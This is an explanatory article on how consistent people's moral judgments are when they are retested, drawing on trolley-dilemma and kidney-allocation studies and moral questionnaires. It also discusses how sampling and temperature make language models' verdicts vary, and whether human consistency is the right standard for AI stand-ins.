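# How consistent are people's moral judgments on retesting, and is that the right standard for AI models?

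## What does it mean to retest a moral judgment?

A person reads that a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and that a bystander can hit a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Asked whether the bystander should hit the switch, the person says yes. A week later the same person reads the same story and says no, though nobody has offered them an argument in the meantime.

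Retesting means asking the same respondent the same moral question again, with nothing morally relevant changed, and comparing the answers. Psychologists routinely retest their questionnaires, but they have rarely set out to retest moral judgments themselves. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found only one earlier study that had directly examined how stable these judgments are over time. The respondent can also be a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Comparing models with people matters in practice because developers already survey people's moral views to build systems that decide as those people would.

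The trolley story is a sacrificial dilemma, in which someone must sacrifice one thing of value to save another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six of these dilemmas, each weighing one death against five, and had people answer on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Other researchers ask people to choose between two actions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described two patients who needed a kidney and asked which should get the only one available.

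"Inconsistent" can mean several things here. The person in the trolley example gave a different answer to the same question. Someone might instead change their answer because the question is now worded as killing one rather than saving five. This is a framing effect, in which the wording, order or point of view changes but the moral facts don't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests for these two separately, by running identical prompts three times and by rewriting each story while keeping the moral conflict the same. Or a person might give different answers to two cases that are morally alike. Many people would hit the switch but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. That is inconsistent only if pushing and switching are morally alike, which is a moral question that no retest can settle.

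Retests of people sometimes change the question slightly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions, and Boerstler and colleagues shuffled which patients appeared on the left and right, so that participants would be less likely to recognise a question and recall their answer. If a model starts each conversation afresh, an experimenter can repeat the prompt exactly, and has good reason to, because rewording can change the answer. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that when models had to pick a label, their choices differed 27% of the time if the question named a different term.

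### Four ways to count

The traditional measure is the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation across respondents between their first and second scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and psychometricians often treat anything above .70 as adequate. It can give a badly wrong impression of how many people changed their minds. Here are ten invented people who rate the trolley case twice, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should divert") through 4 ("neither") to 7 ("definitely should not").

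| Person | Monday | A week later | Changed sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | no |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | no |
| Cem | 1 | 2 | no |
| Dina | 3 | 5 | yes |
| Eli | 3 | 5 | yes |
| Fay | 5 | 3 | yes |
| Gus | 5 | 3 | yes |
| Hana | 7 | 7 | no |
| Ivo | 7 | 7 | no |
| Jo | 7 | 6 | no |

The correlation is .83, well above the conventional threshold, even though four of the ten people switched between "should" and "should not". The six people near the ends of the scale barely moved, and they largely determine the correlation because their answers are far from the average. The other four were near the middle, so they changed sides by moving only a short distance. The correlation can also fall to zero when nobody changes sides, for example if ten people all answer between 1 and 3 both times but swap places within that range. If everyone moves up by exactly two points, the correlation is 1, even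 though everyone who started at 3 has changed sides.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that .70 is only a convention, and that it is hard to say what a lower figure would imply about the trustworthiness of the judgments. So they also counted reversals, which are changes that cross the midpoint of the scale. Between 8 and 20% of participants reversed, depending on the dilemma. They counted moves onto or off the midpoint separately, because going from "should" to "neither" is a smaller change than going from "should" to "should not".

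Calculating a reversal rate takes only two occasions. With more, one can calculate response stability, the share of repetitions on which a respondent gives their own most frequent answer. In Boerstler and colleagues' example, a participant who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The minimum for a two-way choice is 50%, but random answers would score higher on average. Someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would usually get an uneven split, and would average about 62%. With only two repetitions, they would average 75%. Stability figures from studies with different numbers of repetitions are therefore not directly comparable.

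Pairwise disagreement, the chance that two of a respondent's answers to the same question differ, avoids this problem. If a respondent says "yes" *a* times and "no" *b* times in *n* answers, it equals 2*ab* / *n*(*n* − 1). The formula comes from *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), which uses it to measure how often separately trained classifiers contradict each other, but it works for any set of repeated two-way answers. A 9–1 split gives 20% and an 8–2 split gives 36%, so a respondent with 80% stability, which sounds fairly steady, contradicts themselves in more than a third of pairs. Someone who answers by tossing a coin averages 50% pairwise disagreement, regardless of how many times they are asked.

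Pairwise disagreement also lets us measure people and models on the same scale. A correlation has to be calculated across different respondents, and a single model is only one respondent. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports correlations between .72 and .93 for people on personality questionnaires but variances over 100 runs for models, so the two can't be compared directly. For people asked a two-way question twice, the average pairwise disagreement is the reversal rate.

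The same average reversal rate can come from very different populations. A rate of 10% could mean that one person in five answers at random and the rest never change their answers, or that everyone gives their usual answer about 95% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires asking people the same question many times, not just twice.

### How one prompt can yield two verdicts

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, asking the same question twice can produce different text.

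Temperature is a setting that controls how much the draw favours the top-scoring token. The software divides each score *z* by the temperature *T* before converting it, so that a token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Take an invented case in which only two tokens are in play, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1:

| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" | Pairwise disagreement |
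|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |

The model's scores are identical in every row. Only the setting differs, and changing it more than doubles the rate at which the answers contradict each other. Any figure for a model's consistency therefore applies only to a particular setting. A verdict is also rarely a single draw between "yes" and "no". Many models write out their reasoning first, and, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a small difference in an early token can cascade into a different result.

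At temperature 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software usually just takes the top-scoring token. The output can still vary, although in theory it shouldn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if you start with 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Because that size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt sent at different times can get slightly different scores.

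Usually this makes no difference to the answer. But when the top two scores are nearly level, a tiny error can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly finds that rounding has a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. We should therefore expect inconsistent answers on dilemmas that a model scores as close calls. All these effects together produce sampling variation, the differences between a model's answers to an identical prompt. Its size depends heavily on the model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models gave the same answer to identical prompts between 86 and 99% of the time.

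Researchers also have less control over temperature than they used to. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users cannot set it for GPT-5, and documentation from the reseller OpenRouter lists the setting as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone retesting these models has to use the temperature the company has chosen.

### Standing in for someone who wavers

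Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor answering a survey about whether medical resources should go equally to all hospitals or wherever they will treat the most patients. The doctor favours equity one day and efficiency the next, though nothing relevant has changed. If a health authority wants a model to answer in the doctor's place, it is unclear which of these verdicts the model should give. Such a model is a stand-in, meaning that someone uses its verdicts instead of those a person or group would reach.

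The model could aim to match the doctor's actual reflection, the thinking a real person does with limited time, information and attention. It would then succeed if it predicted what the doctor would say. Since the doctor's answers vary, an accurate model would have to vary its answers too, or at least give the probability of each one.

Or it could aim at idealized reflection, the thinking the doctor would do under improved conditions, such as full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning. (Philosophers disagree about which improvements to include and whether they would lead to a single answer.) On this view, the doctor's two replies are only evidence about the target. If the doctor chose efficiency on Tuesday only because they were tired, a model that matches that answer misses the target.

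Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) make a closely related distinction in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, or neither when the two differ, and answer that it depends on why the preference changed. They think the system should follow a change that comes from further reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue or a lapse of attention. But a bare record of choices doesn't show the reason for a change. If the doctor chose equity first and efficiency later, the record would be the same whether the doctor had reconsidered or was tired.

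### Steady and wrong

People don't object when a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, with no good reason for the change, would probably be criticized for inconsistency. Their own worry is that such judgments are unreliable. Incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and if there is no independent way to tell which is mistaken, neither deserves much trust. The same problem arises when two equally competent people disagree.

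Consistency on retesting also matters to philosophers, many of whom test moral theories by reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. No principle can fit a judgment that is "yes" one week and "no" the next.

The argument applies clearly to "the bystander should divert the trolley" and "the bystander should not", but less clearly to a forced choice between two kidney patients with equally strong claims. If either choice is permissible, a participant who picks one patient today and the other tomorrow may have broken a tie twice without making a mistake. A survey with no "either" option will still record this as instability.

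When a question has a correct answer, a respondent's stability limits how often they can give it. Someone who is 80% stable on a two-way question is right at most 80% of the time, but may be right only 20% of the time if their usual answer is wrong. A perfectly stable respondent is either always right or always wrong. A program that always printed "yes" would pass any retest. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies this distinction between consistency and validity to models. The paper counts how often a verdict flips when the options appear in reverse order, and treats that purely as a measure of consistency. It uses separate tests for validity, such as whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story.

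A changed answer can also be an improvement. If the person in the trolley example had spent the week thinking and found a good reason to leave the switch alone, the retest would record the same reversal. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say philosophers need not worry about this kind of instability and would probably welcome it.

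## How often do people change a moral judgment when asked again?

People switch sides on about one sacrificial dilemma in seven when they judge it again a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found this by giving 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. The participants came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and 95% were British.

Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), a master's thesis from the same project, contains the full texts of the dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man on a pier can make loud noises that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that sends poisonous gas into a room with one worker instead of a room with five. A man on a footbridge can push a large stranger into the path of a runaway railcar. A surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the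 organs to save five others. In "Expedition", a hostage can save himself and four others by cutting the throat of a fellow hostage whom a guard dislikes. In "Baby", a mother hiding from soldiers can smother her crying child to save herself and four neighbours. In the last two, the victim will die whatever the agent does.

| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Gave a different rating | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
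| Shark | .62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | .55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | .72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | .61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | .66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | .74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | .66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of all ratings changed, and 14% crossed the scale's midpoint, "neither". Another 11% or so moved onto or off the midpoint. (The paper's table has 6% moving off it and 5% moving onto it, but its discussion section swaps these figures.) So if "neither" counts as an answer in its own right, people contradicted their earlier answer about 25% of the time. Someone who picked points on the scale at random would change their rating 86% of the time and cross the midpoint 37% of the time.

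The average reversal covered 3.56 points, more than half the distance from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". That is a larger change than in the invented table above, where four people near the middle moved from 3 to 5.

The correlation is also misleading in the transplant case, which had the fewest reversals of the six but the second-lowest correlation. This is probably because most people firmly oppose killing the patient. When nearly everyone gives a similar answer, a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation.

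These figures exclude people who weren't reading carefully. Each session included a fake dilemma that ended by telling participants which answer to choose, and 68 of the 356 people who came back for the second session chose a different answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong dropped them because careless answers would have inflated the amount of change.

Having six dilemmas helps to tell whether the 14% reversal rate comes from a few people who answer at random or from many who waver now and then. Over the week, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma, 16% on two, and about 5% on three or four. If all the reversals came from people who chose sides by tossing a coin, those people would make up 28% of the sample, and about 72% of participants would have no reversals. If instead everyone had the same chance of reversing on a given dilemma, about 41% would have none, which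 is much closer to the observed 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also conclude that many people changed their answers on a few dilemmas each. Because the observed figure is slightly above 41%, some people probably do waver more than others, but measuring how much one person wavers on one question takes more repetitions, as in the kidney-allocation experiments.

They also checked whether people had simply become more confident. If so, ratings that changed but stayed on the same side should have moved towards that end of the scale. Only 45% did, about what you would expect if the direction were random. Greater confidence also can't explain why some ratings switched sides.

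### Did they have reasons?

To find out how often people had changed their minds because of further thought or discussion, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong held a third session six to eight days after the second and got usable answers from 241 participants. Judgments were slightly more stable this time. The average correlation between the second and third sessions was .74, 43% of ratings changed, and 12% reversed.

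To test whether people had changed their minds for reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mainly looked at whether the changes lasted. Someone who finds a good argument for a new view should still hold it a week later. But people who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two sessions had almost five times the odds of reversing it afterwards as people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that changes did not generally persist, and that this counts against the idea that people had changed their minds for reasons.

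This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that people who changed their answer were more likely than others to change again, but not how many of them did. If a person's answer in each session were an independent draw, "should" with probability *p* and "should not" with probability 1 − *p*, the chance of reversing between the first two sessions would be 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance of reversing and then reversing back would be *p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*). So if answers varied randomly in this way, half of all reversals would be undone at the next session, no matter which way the person leaned, whereas none would be if every change were permanent.

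With reversal rates of 14 and 12%, odds almost five times as high imply that about a third of reversals flipped back. Rehren reports a ratio of 7.6 for the same people, which implies about two fifths. These estimates are rough because both ratios come from models that adjust for differences between people and between dilemmas, and because some people answered "neither". Still, the result seems to lie between the two extremes, though closer to pure noise. Much of the change was short-lived, but some probably lasted at least a week. The data are public, so someone could count the flips directly.

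A change can also last without a reason behind it, so the third session included two more tests. One was whether reflective people reversed their judgments more often, as they should have if reversals came from reflection. Participants filled in questionnaires on open-minded thinking and on how much they enjoy thinking hard, and solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Open-mindedness made no detectable difference. People who said they enjoyed thinking were more likely to reverse, and people who did well on the puzzles were less likely to, but both effects were very weak. The questionnaire on enjoying thinking also had poor internal consistency in this sample, which makes its result hard to trust.

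In the other test, which relied on participants' own reports, almost half (46.5%) said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, but only 16.2% said they had changed their mind about any of them as a result. These people accounted for 18.8% of the reversals between the first two sessions and 19.0% of those between the second and third. Those figures are generous estimates of how many reversals reasoning explains, because they include every reversal by anyone who reported a change of mind on any dilemma. People who reported a change of mind reversed their judgments hardly more often than other participants did, and some of them had given the same ratings throughout.

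Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are often wrong about why they changed their judgments, so these self-reports aren't strong evidence either way. They suggest that a better experiment would give people arguments against their own view between sessions. The three tests provide little sign that reasons explain most of the changes, but they don't rule out that reasons explain some.

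### Changed minds or bad measurement?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's main caveat is measurement error. People might hold quite stable views about such cases, but an online survey might record those views badly. Other researchers have argued that participants don't take far-fetched dilemmas seriously enough to judge them as they would in real life. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong don't claim to have settled this, and they think psychologists should do more research outside the laboratory.

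Careless clicking is unlikely to explain all the reversals. If people had perfectly stable views and some of their answers were random clicks, nearly one answer in five would have to be random to produce a reversal rate of 14%. That is a lot for a sample that already excluded people who failed attention checks. But measurement error can also be subtler. A participant might picture the footbridge differently the second time, or might use both 3 and 5 to mean "not sure". Mood, tiredness and drink might also affect a judgment, and it isn't obvious whether that is an error in measuring the judgment or a real change in it.

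How much this matters depends on how the answers are used. Some psychologists have used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian, meaning they judge actions by their overall consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would get the opposite classification a week later, which they consider unacceptable. Anyone who trained a model on one answer per person and treated each answer as that person's settled view would have the same problem.

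### Steady totals and unsteady answers

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) reached a much more positive conclusion in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, the earlier study that had looked directly at stability. In two sessions at least eight days apart, 122 adults answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas. The correlation between sessions was .66, and the researchers described people's judgments as highly consistent.

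Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found .66 and describe their result as a replication, but the two numbers measure different things. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers and correlated the averages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a separate correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the correlations.

A person's total can stay the same while their individual answers change. Suppose Kim approves of eight sacrifices out of ten, Lee approves of five, and Mo approves of two. A week later, each of them changes one answer from yes to no and another from no to yes. Their totals are still eight, five and two, so the correlation between the first and second totals is 1, even though a fifth of their answers have reversed.

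In real data the changes won't cancel exactly, but they cancel better as the number of questions grows. In the simplest case, each answer combines a single lasting tendency, such as a general willingness to sacrifice one person for several, with independent noise. If the retest correlation for one question is *r*, the correlation for a total of *k* questions is then *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = .5, a total of five questions has a correlation of .83, and a total of fifteen has .94. The improvement is smaller in practice because people also have lasting views about particular dilemmas. For example, someone might always refuse to push the man but always divert the gas.

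So the two figures of .66 aren't really comparable. If an average of five answers has a correlation of .66, the formula puts the correlation for a single answer at .28 in the simplest case. It would be higher if people have lasting views about particular dilemmas, but it shouldn't be above .66. The single answers that Helzer and colleagues collected were therefore probably less steady than those of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong. Part of the difference may come from the yes-or-no format, where a small change of opinion near the middle counts as a complete switch. The sample was also small enough that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .55 to .75.

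Helzer and colleagues then asked two larger groups, of 130 and 327 people, to make 32 moral judgments each, spread over eight contexts known to affect how often people give utilitarian answers. People who were more utilitarian than others in one context were mostly more utilitarian in the rest too, and the researchers describe the combined scores as almost perfectly consistent. This is good evidence that people have lasting moral tendencies. But people can keep the same ranking even if a context shifts everyone's answers, and a combined score can be very steady when the separate judgments aren't. A stand-in has to judge particular cases, so the stability of single answers is more relevant to it.

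### Moral questionnaires

Most of the other evidence on stability comes from questionnaires that add up many answers. The best known is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its 30 items are statements to agree or disagree with, such as that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. When its developers retested 123 students after an average of 37 days, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from .68 for fairness to .82 for purity. Another team tested 137 people, whose average age was 53, and a month later retested them. The correlations were .46 for fairness and .75 for purity.

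That second group also filled in the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation. Its retest correlations were higher, from .66 for fairness to .87 for duties to family. The same people's answers on the other measure of fairness had a correlation of .46 over the same month, so a low retest figure can reflect the questionnaire as much as the people who fill it in.

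Retest correlations for other instruments vary just as widely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a correlation of .44 for the Moral Judgment Interview, which uses dilemmas to score how advanced a person's moral reasoning is, and .72 for a short written test of the same thing. *Moral expansiveness short form* reports a correlation of .61 after five weeks among 307 people for a scale measuring how widely they extend moral concern. That is below the conventional threshold of .70, even though the scale combines several answers.

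The correlations for sacrificial dilemmas fell in the middle of the range, although Rehren had expected the dilemmas to be less stable than these questionnaires because they are designed to set two moral demands against each other. This supports the claim that the 14% isn't peculiar to trolley-style stories, but the comparison favors the questionnaires because it mostly compares their totals with ratings of single dilemmas. The fairest comparison would use single ratings for both.

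Rehren used public data from 127 people who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times for a study of politics. The second session came about two and a half years after the first, and the third about a year after that. He calculated how often people switched between agreeing and disagreeing with a statement, then averaged the results within each foundation. These averages ranged from 13 to 20% over the first interval and from 10 to 15% over the second.

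Purity had the highest correlation of the five foundations in both intervals (.73 and then .83), but also the highest reversal rate (20% and then 15%). It was therefore the most stable foundation by one measure and the least stable by the other. This is probably because people's opinions about purity differ widely, like the ratings in the invented trolley table.

### Does waiting longer make a difference?

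In the questionnaire data, the reversal rate after two and a half years was 13 to 20%, only slightly above the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found after a week. This suggests that most of the inconsistency appears within days, and that steady drift in moral views adds only a little more over the following years.

This comparison is limited because the dilemmas and the questionnaire statements are different questions, answered by different people. Someone who hesitates over a trolley case might be quite sure that hurting a defenceless animal is wrong, so some of the questionnaire reversals could be real changes of opinion, even if the reversal rate is similar after a longer wait. The drop from 13–20% to 10–15% may not be the effect of waiting one year rather than two and a half, because reversals in the dilemma study also fell, from 14% to 12%, when the wait was a week both times.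 People may settle into their answers with practice, or the less steady participants may drop out.

A cleaner test keeps the questions fixed and varies only the delay. *Moralized Rationality* comes close, using a scale that measures how far people regard relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter. With about a hundred people in each group, the correlation between first and second scores was .75 for those retested after two months and .79 for those retested after four, a difference well within chance. But these are again total scores, and the delays differ by only two months.

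The longest gap between tests is in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026). The economist David Dickinson recontacted 301 people who had answered trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them a version with money. Each bag on the tracks stood for another participant's one-dollar bonus, which would be lost if the trolley hit the bag. Participants knew the software might pick one of their choices at random and carry it out.

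The people who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were more likely to always minimise lost bonuses in the new one (one-tailed *p* = .003). Those who had at least once let the trolley hit the larger group were more likely to do the same with money (*p* = .035). So something about how people approach these problems seems to last for years. But Dickinson changed the question from imaginary deaths to real dollars, and reports whether the old choices predict the new ones rather than how many people switched. About 80% of the sample also came from the top and bottom quarters of a personality measure, and recruiting from the extremes can make people look more predictable than they are. Participants may also have treated the two tasks quite differently. Those who did well on trick puzzles were less likely than others to be consistently utilitarian about imaginary deaths, but more likely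 to be so about real money.

People's attitudes seem to be more stable when they see them as moral. In a test of this, 1,395 students and online workers rated 19 topics, from coffee and Walmart to gun control and same-sex marriage, then rated them again a few days to two months later. Among people who thought their attitude had a strong moral basis, a one-point difference in the first rating went with a .85-point difference in the second, compared with .73 among people who saw a weak moral basis. Stability depended on how the individual saw the topic, not on whether people in general regard it as moral. The pattern varied a lot between topics, and it was reversed for coffee and recycling.

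This is compatible with unstable dilemma judgments. The participants rated how good or bad something was. Someone can feel strongly about gun control for decades and still not know what to do about the gas leak. Conviction may not help much in a sacrificial dilemma, because saving five people and not killing one can both feel like moral requirements.

*Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments* (Faiciuc, 2025) examined how a verdict depends on the questions that came before it. The study gave 179 people a version of the footbridge dilemma repeatedly, raising and then lowering the number of lives at stake. Most people were consistent. The other 24.6% either switched at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their answer at a given number depended on whether the numbers were going up or down. Only hysteresis counts as inconsistency on a retest, because a person who would push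 the man to save a hundred people but not to save five is responding to different facts. The 24.6% includes both patterns, so it is an upper limit on the inconsistency and isn't comparable with the 14%.

These experiments barely cover everyday moral judgments. None of them retested people on whether to report a colleague, break a promise to a friend or lie to spare someone's feelings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call for retests that involve family and friends instead of strangers, and insults or damaged property instead of deaths. Everyday judgments could be more stable, because people have more practice making them, or less stable, because the stakes are lower.

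| Study | Task | Interval | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, sessions 1–2 | Six sacrificial dilemmas, single ratings | 6–8 days | 288 | *r* = .66; 14% reversed |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, sessions 2–3 | Same dilemmas | 6–8 days | 241 | *r* = .74; 12% reversed |
| Helzer and colleagues | Five sacrificial dilemmas, averaged | At least 8 days | 122 | *r* = .66 |
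| Developers' retest, in Rehren | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, scores | 37 days | 123 | *r* = .68 to .82 |
| Later retest, in Rehren | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, scores | 1 month | 137 | *r* = .46 to .75 |
| Same group, in Rehren | Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, scores | 1 month | 137 | *r* = .66 to .87 |
| *Moral expansiveness short form* | Breadth of moral concern, total score | 5 weeks | 307 | *r* = .61 |
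| *Moralized Rationality* | Moral importance of logic and evidence, total score | 2 or 4 months | About 200 | *r* = .77 |
| Political panel, reanalysed by Rehren | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, single statements | 1 year | 127 | *r* = .73 to .83; 10–15% reversed |
| Political panel, reanalysed by Rehren | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, single statements | 2.5 years | 127 | *r* = .68 to .73; 13–20% reversed |
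| Dickinson | Imaginary trolley deaths, then real bonuses | 4–5 years | 301 | Old choices partly predicted new ones |
| Faiciuc | Footbridge with changing numbers of lives | Repeated presentations | 179 | 24.6% switched at a threshold or showed hysteresis |

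## What do many repetitions show about why people waver?

Suppose two people judge the same pair of kidney patients in ten sessions, and each chooses patient A six times and patient B four times.

| | Answers in order |
|---|---|
| First person | A A A A A A B B B B |
| Second person | A B A A B B A A B A |

The first person seems to have changed their mind after the sixth session and stuck to the new answer. The second went back and forth throughout. A researcher who asked them only in the first and last sessions would have recorded a changed answer for the first person and the same answer twice for the second.

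Asking ten times isn't enough by itself to show why someone wavers. Both people have the same response stability (60%) and pairwise disagreement (53%), because these measures count the answers and ignore their order. Researchers also have to look at when the answers changed, how long they took, and which questions produced them.

### Twenty judgments of one case

Boerstler and colleagues asked people on Prolific to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs had randomly chosen features, but six appeared in every session. In the first experiment, participants saw how many decades of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink, and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second experiment used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight.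 It also showed each of the six repeated pairs twice per session, so anyone who finished judged each one twenty times. The analysis covers the 19 of 30 recruits in the first experiment and the 52 of 82 in the second who gave at least half of the answers.

The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one of these, the first patient would live longer, work more and weigh less than the second, and had a parent or other elderly person to look after. Over 99% of choices went to the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time.

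People disagreed about the other three pairs in the second experiment. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent, had waited five years, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and could work 40 hours a week.

| Contested pair | Split of all choices | Average stability | People who never varied | 70–99% stable | Below 70% |
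|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63–37 | 86% | 20 | 26 | 9 |
| Second (described above) | 53–47 | 86% | 15 | 32 | 8 |
| Third | 72–28 | 88% | 23 | 24 | 8 |

(The paper's counts add up to 55 people for each pair, although it reports analysing 52.)

These figures reveal differences between people that an average reversal rate can't. If everyone had the same 86% chance of giving their usual answer each time, only about 5% of people would give it twenty times out of twenty, and about 22% would give it ten times out of ten. But between 27% and 42% never varied. So a contested pair is easy for some people and hard for others. Few people found all the pairs easy, though, which fits the evidence from the sacrificial dilemmas that many people waver on a few questions each.

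Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. This count makes people look less consistent than they were, because one slip in as many as 120 answers spoiled a perfect record. At the rate people departed from their usual answers on the easy pairs, about a third of those who finished the study would have slipped at least once even if they never wavered on a contested pair.

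The averages and the spread around them suggest that two answers by the same person to the same contested pair would differ about 20% of the time. The reversal rate for sacrificial dilemmas was lower, at 14%, but those dilemmas had a "neither" option, and another 11% of ratings moved onto or off it. If those people had been forced to pick a side and had chosen at random, half of them would have reversed, and the rate would have been at least 19%. The two kinds of question may therefore produce about the same amount of wavering.

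People still agreed with themselves much more than with each other. On the second pair, random answers from two different participants would differ about half the time.

### Haste or hesitation?

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people waver, though someone making 60 of these comparisons in a row might rush some of them. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by leaving out the quick answers, which should have made the results steadier if haste were to blame. In the second experiment, average stability over all six pairs was 93.1% with every answer included and 92.1% with only those that took nine seconds or more, a difference well within chance.

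They then compared how long participants took to give their usual answer with how long they took to give the other one. On the pair described above, usual answers took 9.1 seconds on average and unusual ones took 13.7. Unusual answers also took longer on average for the other two contested pairs.

This comparison pools everyone's answers, so the pattern could appear even if nobody slows down before an unusual answer, provided that slower people also waver more. An older experiment helps to rule that out. In *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments* (Koriat and Adiv, 2011), 41 students said seven times over two days whether they were for or against 48 things, including the death penalty and legalised abortion. They repeated their first answer 94% of the time. When a student's answers to a question varied, the usual answer took 2.29 seconds on average and the rare one 3.49 seconds. Of the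 40 students with enough data, 29 were slower when they gave the rare answer. Students were also less confident in the rare answer, rating their confidence at 45 out of 100, compared with 60 for the usual one.

Koriat and Adiv explain this with a simple model in which people construct an opinion from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than looking up a ready-made one. Each consideration counts for one side or the other. People stop when three in a row favor the same side, or after seven, and choose the side that most of the considerations favored.

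Suppose 70% of the considerations a person could think of favour patient A. The model predicts that this person will choose A 86% of the time, which is also the average stability on two of the contested kidney pairs. The model also explains why the unusual answers are slow. The first three considerations all favour A with probability .7³, or 34%, and all favour B with probability .3³, or about 3%, so quick decisions are nearly always for A. The person chooses B in 7% of the decisions that stop after three considerations and 17% of those that take longer.

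On this account, someone can take their time, read the question correctly, have the same store of considerations as yesterday, and still give a different answer. Koriat (2013) found a similar pattern when people stated everyday preferences five times. They were more confident when they chose the option they picked more often, and their confidence the first time predicted whether they would choose the same thing again.

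The model is deliberately crude (for instance, it weights all considerations equally), and nobody has observed the considerations directly. Confidence could also cause consistency, if people repeat an answer because they remember being sure of it. But the response times make it hard to argue that most wavering comes from clicking too fast.

### Close calls

The other explanation that Boerstler and colleagues tested is that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. To measure this, they needed an estimate of how much each participant cared about each feature. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a priority score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. The difference between the scores determines the odds of choosing one patient over the other:

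ln(*P*(choose A) / *P*(choose B)) = *β*₁(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *β*₂(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + …

Here *A*₁ and *B*₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and *β*₁ is the weight this participant puts on that feature. Software finds the weights that best fit the participant's choices.

The example below uses the one pair in the first experiment that clearly divided people. The features are real, but the weights are those of an invented participant.

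| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| Dependent children | 0 | 1 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Drinks per day | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Decades of life gained | 2 | 2 | +0.8 | 0 |
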